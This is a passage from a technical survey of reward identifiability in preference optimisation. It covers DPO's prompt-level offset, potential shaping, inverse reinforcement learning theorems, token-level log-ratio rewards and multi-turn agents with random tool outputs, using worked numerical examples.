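The offset does matter in data from numerical ratings and thumbs-up buttons, because a person judges one response on its own. *KTO* (2024) introduces a method that learns from such judgements, using a model of human satisfaction in which people measure rewards against a reference point. It proves that two equivalent rewards can lead to different levels of satisfaction if the reference point stays fixed. For example, if satisfaction is σ(r − 3), the tax answers score 0.12 and 0.27 and the geography answers score 0.88 and 0.95, even though the preferences and optimal policies for the two questions are the same.

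One remedy is to learn the offset separately. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second function, V(x), alongside the policy. Their loss is the average of

½ {r(x, y) − V(x) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]}².

If the training responses cover everything the reference policy can produce, the loss provably has only one minimum, which is the optimal policy together with V(x) = β log Z(x). The log-ratio reward plus V(x) then equals the original reward exactly. Under the same four assumptions, adding this function of the prompt therefore makes it possible to represent individual reward functions, not just classes of them.

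Leaving V(x) out would distort the policy. Fitting log-ratio rewards directly to the ratings in the table, with equal weight on both responses, would give the better tax answer a probability of about 60% and the better geography answer about 54%, when both should be 73%. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for assuming that the normaliser is the same for every prompt in a batch. Their own method outperformed KTO in tests on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, using T5 language models of up to 3 billion parameters.

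Viano and colleagues use ratings differently. They keep pairs of responses and add the rating gap, which is the preferred response's rating minus the other's. Their main method, RDPO, adds the rating to the reward that the policy should maximise, with a weight of β/β₁, where a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. The loss on one comparison becomes

−log σ(log-ratio reward gap − (β/β₁) × rating gap).

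The normaliser cancels as it does in DPO. A second method, ML-RDPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that penalises the squared difference between the rating gap and the log-ratio reward gap. Both methods treat a pair of responses rated 1 and 2 exactly like a pair rated 5 and 6.

The rating gap is still useful because large reward differences are hard to measure from choices alone. The better response wins 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10, and telling these rates apart takes very many comparisons. Viano and colleagues note that for all known methods that use only comparisons, the data required grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. They prove that it grows only polynomially for ML-RDPO.

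RDPO was tested with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks. It came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. When the ratings within some of the pairs were swapped, results worsened quickly with β₁ at 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ at 1/10.

RDPO also changes the log-ratio reward to represent, up to an offset, the sum of the reward behind people's choices and the weighted rating. In the main experiments, both β and β₁ were 0.1, so the weight was 1. If the ratings were perfectly accurate, the log-ratio reward gaps would be twice the true ones, and the policy would be optimal for the true reward at a β of 0.05.

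Viano and colleagues begin with the problem that a preference doesn't show whether both responses are good, both are bad, or one is good and one is bad. A rating gap doesn't separate two good responses from two bad ones either. In their conclusion, the researchers acknowledge that their methods may waste information when individual ratings are available, and they leave this as an open question.

In the example with responses A, B and C, if the data contain only A and C, a rating gap of 1 leaves the probability of B undetermined. Individual ratings of 1 for A and 0 for C would not determine it either, because the offset depends on B's reward. If the offset were also known to be 1.329, the log-ratio rewards would have to be −0.329 for A and −1.329 for C. Their probabilities would then be 0.360 and 0.053, which leaves 0.587 for B.

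## What an optimal policy reveals about the reward behind it

The offset that DPO leaves out is one case of an older problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Theorems in this field describe how much of the reward one can work out from an optimal policy, even with unlimited observations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observing optimal policies is enough to recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function.

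### Behaviour without a penalty

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose a model trained without a KL penalty always gives B. If this policy is optimal, we can conclude only that neither A nor C has a higher reward than B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit, but so do −5, 100 and 99. A reward of zero for every response also fits, because every policy is then optimal.

Most research on this problem concerns tasks with several steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a. It maximises the sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ and the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. Answering a prompt is a one-step task in which the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and γ can be 0 because nothing follows.

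With several steps, an action can be attractive because it pays well now or because it leads somewhere good, and behaviour alone may not show which. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) made part of this ambiguity precise in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

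Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Along any sequence of states, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the discounted −Φ(s′) at the next, so the total discounted reward changes only by −Φ of the starting state. No action can affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

Developers use shaping to speed up training by rewarding progress before the agent reaches its goal. But if an agent gets a bonus for each step towards a goal and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth. Potential shaping prevents this by penalizing steps away from the goal.

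In a one-step task, the potential after the response is zero, so shaping subtracts Φ(x) from the reward of every response to prompt x. A prompt-level offset is therefore the one-step case of potential shaping.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policy in every environment. In a particular environment, many other changes may preserve it too. For example, always answering B remains optimal when B's reward rises from 2 to 20, even though that change isn't an offset.

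### Behaviour with a penalty

A penalty or bonus that favours randomness makes behaviour much more informative. In the setting that Cao and colleagues study, the agent earns r(s, a) − λ log π(a | s) at each step. Averaged over actions, the second term is λ times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. Here λ has the role that beta has in DPO. The optimal policy is

π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ),

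where V(s) is the best total the agent can expect from state s, including entropy, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′) | s, a]. Since the probabilities add up to one, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ), with the sum running over actions.

Cao and colleagues prove that a reward has π as its optimal policy exactly when

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a]

for some function v of the state. Every choice of v is allowed, and v is then the value function V for that reward. The theorem requires π to give every action a positive probability.

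Half of the proof consists of taking the logarithm of the optimal policy's formula and solving for r(s, a), which gives the equation above with V in place of v.

The other half shows that every v works. Choose any v, define r by the equation, and let V be the value function that this reward really has. Substituting r into the formula for V and writing g = (V − v) / λ gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γE[g(s′) | s, a]).

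Let M be the largest value of g. The right-hand side is an average of terms no larger than exp(γM), so M ≤ γM. Since γ is less than 1, M cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest value of g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the optimal policy is π.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards. The policy gives only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state add up to one. The 10 missing numbers are the values of v.

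Replacing entropy with a KL penalty takes one more line. The agent now earns r − β log(π / π_ref), which equals (r + β log π_ref) − β log π. This is the entropy problem with β log π_ref added to the reward, so the theorem becomes

r(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a].

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) state this version in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Setting γ to zero removes the last term and leaves the DPO formula, with v(x) = β log Z(x) as the offset. The log-ratio reward is the compatible reward for which v is zero at every prompt.

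Every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward, so finding a reward that explains a model's behaviour doesn't show that developers trained the model on that reward, or that the model optimises anything. The reward is "behind" the policy only if the policy is optimal for some reward under the assumed penalty.

### What a second policy adds

A second policy can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Suppose two people with the same rewards but different discount factors choose between a job and a training course. The course pays 1 less now but leads to a payment 2 higher next year, and the example ends there. With λ at 1 and a discount factor of γ, the log-odds of choosing the course are −1 + 2γ. The person with a discount factor of 0.9 has log-odds of 0.8 and chooses the course 69% of the time. The person with a discount factor of 0.4 has log-odds of −0.2 and chooses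 it 45% of the time.

An observer who sees only the first person can't tell whether the course gives more reward now or later. An observer who sets v to zero assumes that it gives 0.8 more now, and so wrongly predicts that the second person will also choose it 69% of the time. Observing both people gives two equations, d + 0.9w = 0.8 and d + 0.4w = −0.2, where d is the immediate difference in reward and w is the later difference. Solving them gives d = −1 and w = 2.

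The discount factors need to be far enough apart. If they were 0.9 and 0.85, an error of 0.05 in one person's estimated log-odds would change the estimate of w by 1.

Even the two original policies don't determine the whole reward function in this example. Paying both people 5 more in the first year, whatever they chose, would change neither policy. To recover the reward function up to a single constant, the observer needs an environment in which actions affect the state in enough different ways. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the conditions of Cao and colleagues into a test of the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. One environment with two discount factors passes this test if, for every non-constant function of the state, the choice of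 action affects the function's expected next value in at least one state. Two different environments can also be enough, because changing where actions lead changes how much future value each action brings.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. An optimiser given the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true ones. When the optimiser was also given the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

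None of this helps to recover the offset in DPO. When γ is zero, future value has no effect on the policy, so it doesn't need to be separated from the reward. Changing beta or the reference policy doesn't help either. If beta and the reference policy are known, one optimal policy determines all the reward gaps at each prompt. These gaps determine the optimal policy for every other beta and reference policy, so a second optimal policy adds no information about the reward.

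In the earlier example with beta at 1, the log-ratio rewards were −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329. If the reference probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the rewards become −0.182, 0.818 and −1.182. Anyone could calculate the second set of rewards from the first without knowing the offset.

If two models supposedly trained on the same reward imply different reward gaps, at least one is not the optimal policy for that reward.

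Treating the prompts as one long sequence with γ above zero doesn't recover the offset if the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the model's answer. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to recover the reward when part of the state changes independently of both the actions and the rest of the state, as the weather often does in planning problems. Prompts drawn from a dataset change this way. A conversation is different because a response can affect what the user asks next.

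Assumptions about the reward can determine what extra policies leave undetermined. Rolland and colleagues also show that rewards that are weighted sums of known features can sometimes be recovered exactly, including the constant. Suppose we assume that a response earns a fixed amount for each correct fact it contains. If a response with two correct facts earns 2 more than a response with one, each fact is worth 2 and the rewards are 4 and 2. The constant comes from the assumption that a response with no correct facts earns zero, and the policy provides no evidence for that assumption.

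### The unit of reward

If the observer does not know beta, a policy determines only the reward divided by beta, again up to an offset. Rewards of 10, 20 and 0 with a beta of 10 produce the same policy as rewards of 1, 2 and 0 with a beta of 1. An outsider who has the trained model and its reference model can compute log(π / π_ref), but cannot tell whether the developer used large rewards and a strong penalty or small rewards and a weak one.

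Preference data fix the scale of the reward only under an assumption about noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time. One way to derive the model is to suppose that a person adds a random error to each reward and picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.81. If the errors were twice as large, rewards twice as large would lead to the same choices.

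Misjudging the size of the noise in people's choices has the same limited effect as changing beta. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 0, and the errors are twice as large as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. People then choose B over A 73% of the time, and DPO infers a reward gap of 1 between them instead of 2. With beta at 1, DPO produces the policy (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), which is optimal for the true rewards at a beta of 2.

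Assuming the wrong noise distribution can distort the reward gaps. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the difference between the errors follows a standard normal distribution. People then choose B over A and A over C 84.1% of the time each, and B over C 97.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two pairs each imply a gap of 1.67, which would put B 3.34 above C, but the direct comparison of B and C implies a gap of 3.76. No set of scores fits all three rates, so DPO can only approximate them.

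### Learning without a noise model

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops the assumption about the shape of the noise. For a KL penalty, his model gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

G(log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]),

where G is an unknown function that never decreases. DPO is the case in which G(u) = σ(βu). Economists call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, the difference in brackets. If F is the true distribution of the noise, then G(u) = F(βu). Beta disappears into the unknown function, and the data cannot determine it separately.

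It is surprising that the sizes of the gaps can still be identified. Suppose two responses to one prompt have a reward gap of 1, two responses to another prompt have a gap of 2, and people choose the better response 70% and 80% of the time, respectively. If G is unknown, gaps of 1 and 3 would explain these choices equally well, because G could assign 80% to a gap of 3.

A third response limits this freedom because gaps must add up. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A must score 2 above C. Changing the gap of 2 to 3 without changing the gaps of 1 would break the addition. Kallus proves that if the data contain enough such triples, with a rich enough range of gaps, only multiplying every gap by the same constant preserves the addition everywhere. The data then determine the reward up to one positive scale factor shared by all prompts and a separate offset for each prompt.

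An unknown scale makes a fixed beta hard to interpret, so Kallus instead limits the average KL divergence from the reference policy and adjusts beta to meet that limit. In the example, this KL divergence is 0.205 for the policy (0.360, 0.587, 0.053). With the limit at 0.205, this policy is the best one whether the rewards are 1, 2 and 0 or 100, 200 and 0.

The approach still needs strong assumptions. The set of policies it searches must include the optimal one, and the same noise distribution must apply to every prompt. If people make larger errors on medical questions than on recipes, the scale factor can differ between the two, and the method may use too much of its KL limit on the recipes. Kallus tests the approach on synthetic data and on UltraFeedback with Qwen3 language models, and presents the experiments as proofs of concept.

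### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) puts results like these into one framework. It treats a data source as a function that maps a reward to the data it would generate with unlimited observations. Rewards that generate the same data form a group, and these groups make up the source's invariance partition. No learning method can tell apart two rewards in the same group without other information or assumptions.

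A use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy, also partitions rewards, grouping together those that give the same result. A data source is good enough for that use if all the rewards in each of its groups give the same result. The two lemmas behind DPO and their converses mean that same-prompt comparisons and KL-penalised optimal policies partition rewards in the same way.

For each kind of data, the table lists changes to the reward that leave that data the same. The last column applies these results to one-step tasks, such as answering a prompt.

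| Data | Undetectable changes in general | Undetectable changes with one step |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions, with no penalty | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Any change that keeps the same responses best |
| Optimal policy with an entropy bonus of known weight | Potential shaping; moving reward between possible next states without changing its average | A prompt-level offset |
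| Exact total reward of every trajectory | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states | None |
| Noisy comparisons between any two trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states | One constant for all prompts |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over trajectories | The same shaping, and multiplication by a positive number | One constant and one positive factor for all prompts |

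A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The three kinds of trajectory data also give no information about rewards for transitions that can never happen.

The second row corrects a claim by Adamczyk and colleagues, who write that potential shaping is the only change to the reward that preserves the optimal policy under a penalty. This is true of the average reward for each action, but not of rewards that also depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching one state and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching the other need not be potential shaping, yet it leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the average reward stays the same.

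The noisy comparisons in the fourth row leave only one constant in the reward undetermined because some of them compare trajectories with different starting states. For a language model, that means comparing responses to different prompts, which DPO does not do.

The table also shows that a policy with some randomness can reveal more than one that always picks the best action. A policy that always answers B shows only that B is best, whereas the probabilities (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) reveal every gap between the rewards. The randomness is useful because it depends on the rewards. A policy that answers B 90% of the time and otherwise picks a response at random also reveals only that B is best.

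These results assume that the data come from exactly the process in the model. Skalse and colleagues describe what remains uncertain about the reward when, for instance, people choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. If people don't choose that way, a method may infer a reward outside the true reward's group, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

### Picking one reward, and larger spaces

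When several rewards fit the data equally well, researchers can agree on a rule for picking one. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) pick the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting states and actions by how often the expert visits them. In a one-step problem, their rule subtracts the policy's average reward at each prompt. Applied to the KL example with beta at 1, it turns rewards of 1, 2 and 0 into −0.534, 0.466 and −1.534. These differ from one another by the same amounts as DPO's log-ratio rewards, but they average zero over the policy's own responses.

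Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects a representative reward but doesn't remove the ambiguity. The rule gives a definite target, so one can study how quickly an estimate approaches it. They first estimate the expert's policy and then compute the reward from it. They prove that the second step adds little to the error of the first as long as no action's probability is too close to zero.

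The theorem of Cao and colleagues covers finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to very general spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards. The compatible rewards again differ by potential shaping, but they can also differ in situations with zero probability. For example, if a robot chooses a steering angle from a continuous range, changing the reward for one exact angle doesn't affect its behaviour. This exception doesn't apply to a language model with full support, because it gives every response a positive probability.

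Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that every group of compatible rewards contains β log p, where p is the policy's probability density relative to a fixed measure. They call this reward myopic because the best attainable total under it is zero from every state, so the agent has no reason to look ahead. For a single prompt, if we take the reference policy as the fixed measure, p is π / π_ref and β log p is DPO's log-ratio reward. Their result extends Theorem 1 of the DPO paper to tasks with several steps.

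## Whether token-by-token log-ratios can represent any reward

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the log-ratio reward of a response is the sum of the log-ratio rewards of its tokens. Some other rewards are also given for parts of a response, for example when a checker marks each step of a calculation. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues prove that token log-ratios can represent any such reward up to potential shaping. The proof requires that nothing random happens between tokens, which is true of plain text but often false of agents that use tools or talk to people.

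### Text as a series of decisions

The state, s, is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action, a, is the next token. The next state, s′, is s with that token added, so transitions are deterministic. A token-level reward r(s, a) scores each token, and the reward of the whole response, R(y), is the undiscounted sum of these scores. In RLHF, trainers usually assign the reward model's whole score to the last token but apply the KL penalty at every token.

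A token can be valuable because of what it makes possible later. The soft value V(s) is the most that a policy can still earn from state s, counting future rewards minus future KL penalties. It is zero once the response is complete. Before that, it follows the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / β), with the sum running over possible next tokens.

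Each state is a small copy of the single-prompt problem solved earlier, with Q as the reward and V(s) as β log Z. The best policy is therefore π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / β). Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives the central equation of *From r to Q*, which is the earlier formula for tasks with several steps, without discounting or randomness:

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

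A token's log-ratio reward is its own reward plus the change it causes in the soft value V. When the log-ratio rewards are summed over a whole response, every V term except V(x) cancels, as potentials do in reward shaping, leaving R(y) − V(x). Since V(x) equals β log Z(x), this is the same as the formula for whole responses.

Rafailov and colleagues include β log π_ref(a | s) in their Q. With that term, Q/β equals the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into token probabilities) up to a constant that depends only on the state. This is why their subtitle calls a language model "secretly a Q-function".

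### The theorem and its conditions

*From r to Q* states in Theorem 1 that every class of token-level rewards contains one of the form β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]. Two rewards belong to the same class if they differ by potential shaping. In the heading above the theorem, the paper claims that DPO can represent "any dense reward function", where dense means that rewards are given throughout the response. As with the theorem for whole responses, this claim holds for classes but not for every individual reward.

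The theorem requires deterministic transitions, so that the V terms cancel exactly. Both responses in a comparison must start from the same prompt, because V(x) would otherwise remain in the difference between them. Both must also be complete, with a value of zero at the end, because the soft values at the points where unfinished responses stop usually differ and would not cancel. The earlier assumptions of full support, finite rewards and an unrestricted policy class still apply. A limit on response length is also useful, since the soft Bellman equation is solved backwards from the end.

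The same argument applies to image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. The model samples the next version of the image, and that version is the next state, so all the randomness again comes from the model.

### Why the tree matters

The only way to reach a given piece of text is to write its tokens in order, so the possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, and each possible next token is a branch.

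Suppose two token-level rewards, r and r′, give every complete response the same total, apart from a constant c for the prompt. Let D(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens that lead from the prompt to s. Since only one path leads to s, D depends on nothing but s, and

r′(s, a) − r(s, a) = D(s′) − D(s).

At the end of every response, D equals c. Subtracting c from D everywhere gives a potential that is zero at the end, so r′ is a shaped version of r. Conversely, shaping with a potential that is zero at the end changes the total for every response to a prompt x by the same amount, −Φ(x). Two rewards are therefore in the same class exactly when, for each prompt, their totals differ by a constant.

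*From r to Q* defines equivalence without requiring the potential to be zero at the end of a response, but the theorem needs this condition. In a tree, any change to the reward can be written as a difference in potential, even a change that makes a different response the best one. Without the condition, a reward of zero for everything would therefore be equivalent to a reward of 1 for a single response.

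Spreading a reward over tokens can change its total. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide a reward model's score among tokens according to the model's attention weights, which indicate how much it relied on each token. They use potential shaping to prove that the best policy stays the same. In their basic version, however, they add these shares to the original score, so the potential at the end equals the score and every total doubles. This is harmless without a KL penalty, but with one it has the same effect as halving beta. They also describe a mixture of the two rewards that avoids this problem by keeping the totals fixed.

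### Two tokens, two steps

Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each either a or b. The reference policy chooses each with probability one half, and beta is 1. The response "aa" earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0.

We compute the soft values backwards from the last token. After a first a, the soft value is log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620. After a first b, no reward is possible, so the soft value is 0. At the start, it is log(0.5 × exp(0.620) + 0.5) = 0.357. The first a in "aa" raises the soft value from 0.357 to 0.620, so its log-ratio reward is 0.263. The second a takes it from 0.620 to the final reward of 1, so its log-ratio reward is 0.380. The two log-ratio rewards sum to 0.643, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting soft value of 0.357.

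The table compares the log-ratio rewards with two other ways of dividing up the same reward.

| Token | Paid at the end | Paid early | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0 | 1 | 0.263 |
| b, first | 0 | 0 | −0.357 |
| a, after a | 1 | 0 | 0.380 |
| b, after a | 0 | −1 | −0.620 |
| a or b, after b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for "aa" | 1 | 1 | 0.643 |
| Total for any other response | 0 | 0 | −0.357 |

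In all three columns, "aa" beats every other response by 1. People comparing complete responses would therefore make the same choices in each case, and we couldn't tell from those choices whether the first a or the second earned the reward. The best policy is also the same in each case. It writes "aa" 47.5% of the time and each other response 17.5% of the time. Specifying the six token rewards takes six numbers, but the comparisons determine only three, the gaps between the four responses' total rewards. The other three are the potentials at the prompt, after a and after b.

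The log-ratio for a token always equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the optimal advantage function, which measures how much the value of choosing token a in state s exceeds the value of s. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as the change a token makes to a response's prospects when the reference policy writes the rest.

The division of credit therefore depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. Suppose the reference policy in the example has a 90% chance of producing a second "a" after the first. The log-ratio rewards for the two tokens in "aa" become 0.362 and 0.065. The second "a" is just as necessary as before, but it gets little credit because the reference policy would probably have produced it anyway.

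### Credit from limited data

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a response contributed to its reward. In theory, DPO does this as a by-product. If the data determined the total log-ratio of every possible response, each token's log-ratio would also be determined, because next-token probabilities must add up to one in every state.

Real data cover few of the possible responses. Suppose people in the two-token example only ever compare "aa" with "bb", and prefer "aa" 73% of the time. One policy that fits these preferences chooses "a" as the first token with probability 0.73 and then chooses the second token evenly, which gives the first token all the credit. Another chooses the first token evenly and then chooses "a" as the second with probability 0.73, regardless of the first token, which gives the second token all the credit. Both policies have the same DPO loss.

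The loss doesn't favour either, because it depends only on the sums of the token log-ratios. In each pair, it pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response with equal weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) criticises this as coarse supervision that ignores what each action contributed. Training on many pairs can still give tokens different credit, because when two responses share an opening, the upward and downward pushes on its tokens cancel. For example, comparing "aa" with "ab" changes only the second token's log-probability.

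In an encouraging early test in 2024, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratio rewards from their summarisation model changed at the two errors and little elsewhere. They published three examples of this kind and called for larger studies.

They also tested beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them. By the soft Bellman equation, β log π of a partial text equals, up to a constant, the sum of the rewards and reference terms so far and the soft value of what remains. Searching for probable text under the best policy is therefore the same as searching for high reward near the reference policy. Keeping five partial texts improved win rates on Reddit summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries longer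 and worse, which the researchers took as a sign of over-optimisation.

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used weighted token log-ratios from a DPO model to decide which partial responses to abandon. With the same computing budget, this method won about 60% of comparisons against generating complete responses and keeping the best. Ordinary reward models were unsuitable because their scores for partial responses correlated only weakly with their scores for the finished ones.

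In a later, less favourable paper, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe token credit learned from whole responses as "weakly identified". They tested reward models on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in worked solutions to mathematics problems. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, DPO's log-ratios averaged an F1 score of 27.8 out of 100, compared with 38.2 for an explicit model that scores tokens.

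Their remedy keeps the log-ratio but changes its training target. At each token, they average the log-ratios so far and train this average to predict whether the final answer will be correct. This raised the F1 score to 39.1. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the improvement was smaller, from 42.4 to 45.6. When the task was to pick the best of several complete solutions, the scores rose from 26.3 to 28.1 for the small model and barely changed for the large one. We would expect this from the tree argument, because comparisons of complete responses constrain the totals much more than how those totals are divided among tokens.

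### Giving tokens different weights

Several variants of DPO change how much each token counts. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight and derives the loss from a KL penalty with the same weights. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) updates the weights during training, because the tokens with the largest log-ratios change as the model learns. In one run, only about a third of the tokens whose weights were in the top 20% early in training were still in the top 20% at the end.

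Se-DPO starts from an objective in which each token has its own penalty strength, β_t. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisers of the individual tokens then don't cancel between two responses, and they call their loss an approximation. The normalisers don't cancel because each token is treated as a separate problem. If we include the value of later tokens, and β_t depends only on the text so far, then β_t log(π/π_ref) is again r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). Summed over a response, the value terms cancel except for V(x), which is the same for both responses.

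Se-DPO doesn't meet that condition, since its weights also depend on the token chosen. Its loss also gives more weight to tokens with a small β_t, whereas the derivation would give them less. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the method, and the evidence for it is experimental. In one setting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, another test of response quality, from 8.2 to 6.9.

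*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical change by applying the Bradley-Terry model to single tokens. It assumes that if people prefer one response, its token at each position tends to beat the other response's token at that position. After the responses diverge, the two tokens follow different texts, so the comparison contains the soft values of two different states. These values don't cancel, so the method either uses a small trained network to estimate them or replaces Q with an advantage.

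This method aims for a policy that is optimal in every state, but the extra information this requires comes from the assumption, not the data. A response can win because of its conclusion despite a worse opening, and people who compared only complete responses never said which opening they preferred.

### When the environment is random

An agent that searches the web or talks to a customer doesn't control what comes back. The soft Bellman equation then contains an average over possible next states, so E[V(s′)] replaces V(s′) in the formula for the log-ratio reward. The V terms no longer cancel, because the value that the agent expected differs from the value of the state that it reached. Adding up the steps gives the formula that Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derive in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*:

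total reward = sum of log-ratio rewards + V(x) + Σ {V(s′) − E[V(s′)]}.

The last sum measures luck. It is positive when the environment's responses leave the agent better off than expected. Two attempts at the same task can have different luck, so this term does not cancel when we compare them.

Suppose an assistant can either guess an answer, which earns 1, or query a tool. The query earns 10 if the tool finds the right document, which happens 20% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The task ends after either choice. Beta is 1, and the reference policy chooses each option half the time. A query earns 2 on average, which is 1 more than a guess, so the best policy queries 73% of the time.

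Now suppose people compare queries with guesses after seeing the results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they almost always prefer a successful query to a guess, and they prefer a failed query to a guess 27% of the time. Overall, they prefer the query in 41.5% of comparisons. The log-ratio of the decision to query can't depend on whether the tool succeeded, because the assistant decides before the tool replies. The DPO loss is therefore lowest for a policy that queries 41.5% of the time, and more data won't correct this. An explicit reward model can take the tool's reply as input and learn the rewards of 10, 0 and 1 up to an additive constant. Reinforcement learning can then use these rewards to find the right policy.

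Treating the tool's reply as text the assistant wrote causes the opposite error. The loss then treats success as something the assistant can make more likely, as it can with its own words. If the reference model predicts the tool's replies at their true rates, the fitted policy queries the tool 99.9% of the time.

DPO relies on two rewards predicting the same preferences exactly when they have the same optimal policy, which is not true in this example. A tool that always earned 2 would have the same optimal policy as this one, but with it people would prefer a query to a guess 73% of the time.

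### Training agents over several turns

One response is to use only tasks where the luck term is zero. Xiong and colleagues train models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, where the code usually determines the output. Their loss adds up the log-ratios of the model's own tokens and leaves out the tool's output. Repeated rounds of this training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *DRIFT* (2026) also assumes a deterministic environment, in which a wrong answer always gets the same message to try again.

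For random environments, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate V and using it to correct each comparison for luck. Richemond and colleagues similarly learn the offset from single ratings. Xiong and colleagues leave their proposal to future work and note that it would make DPO less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) instead penalises departures from how often the reference policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The normaliser is then the same in every state, and it cancels once the loss also adjusts for the lengths of the two attempts. But the formula treats these frequencies as free to vary, when they depend partly on things the agent can't control, such as how often a tool succeeds.

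Other methods estimate values directly. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) defines a Q-function in terms of preferences and proves that its algorithm solves the multi-turn problem, which includes ordinary text generation as the deterministic special case. *Turn-PPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a learned value for each turn, partly because estimates from sampled attempts are unstable when the model can't control the replies it receives.

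Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that, even with randomness, β log(π/π_ref) equals Q(s, a) − V(s) for an optimal policy. In the tool example, the best policy has log-ratio rewards of 0.380 for querying and −0.620 for guessing. These differ by 1, which is the true difference in average reward. But fitting log-ratios to comparisons of outcomes fails to find that policy.

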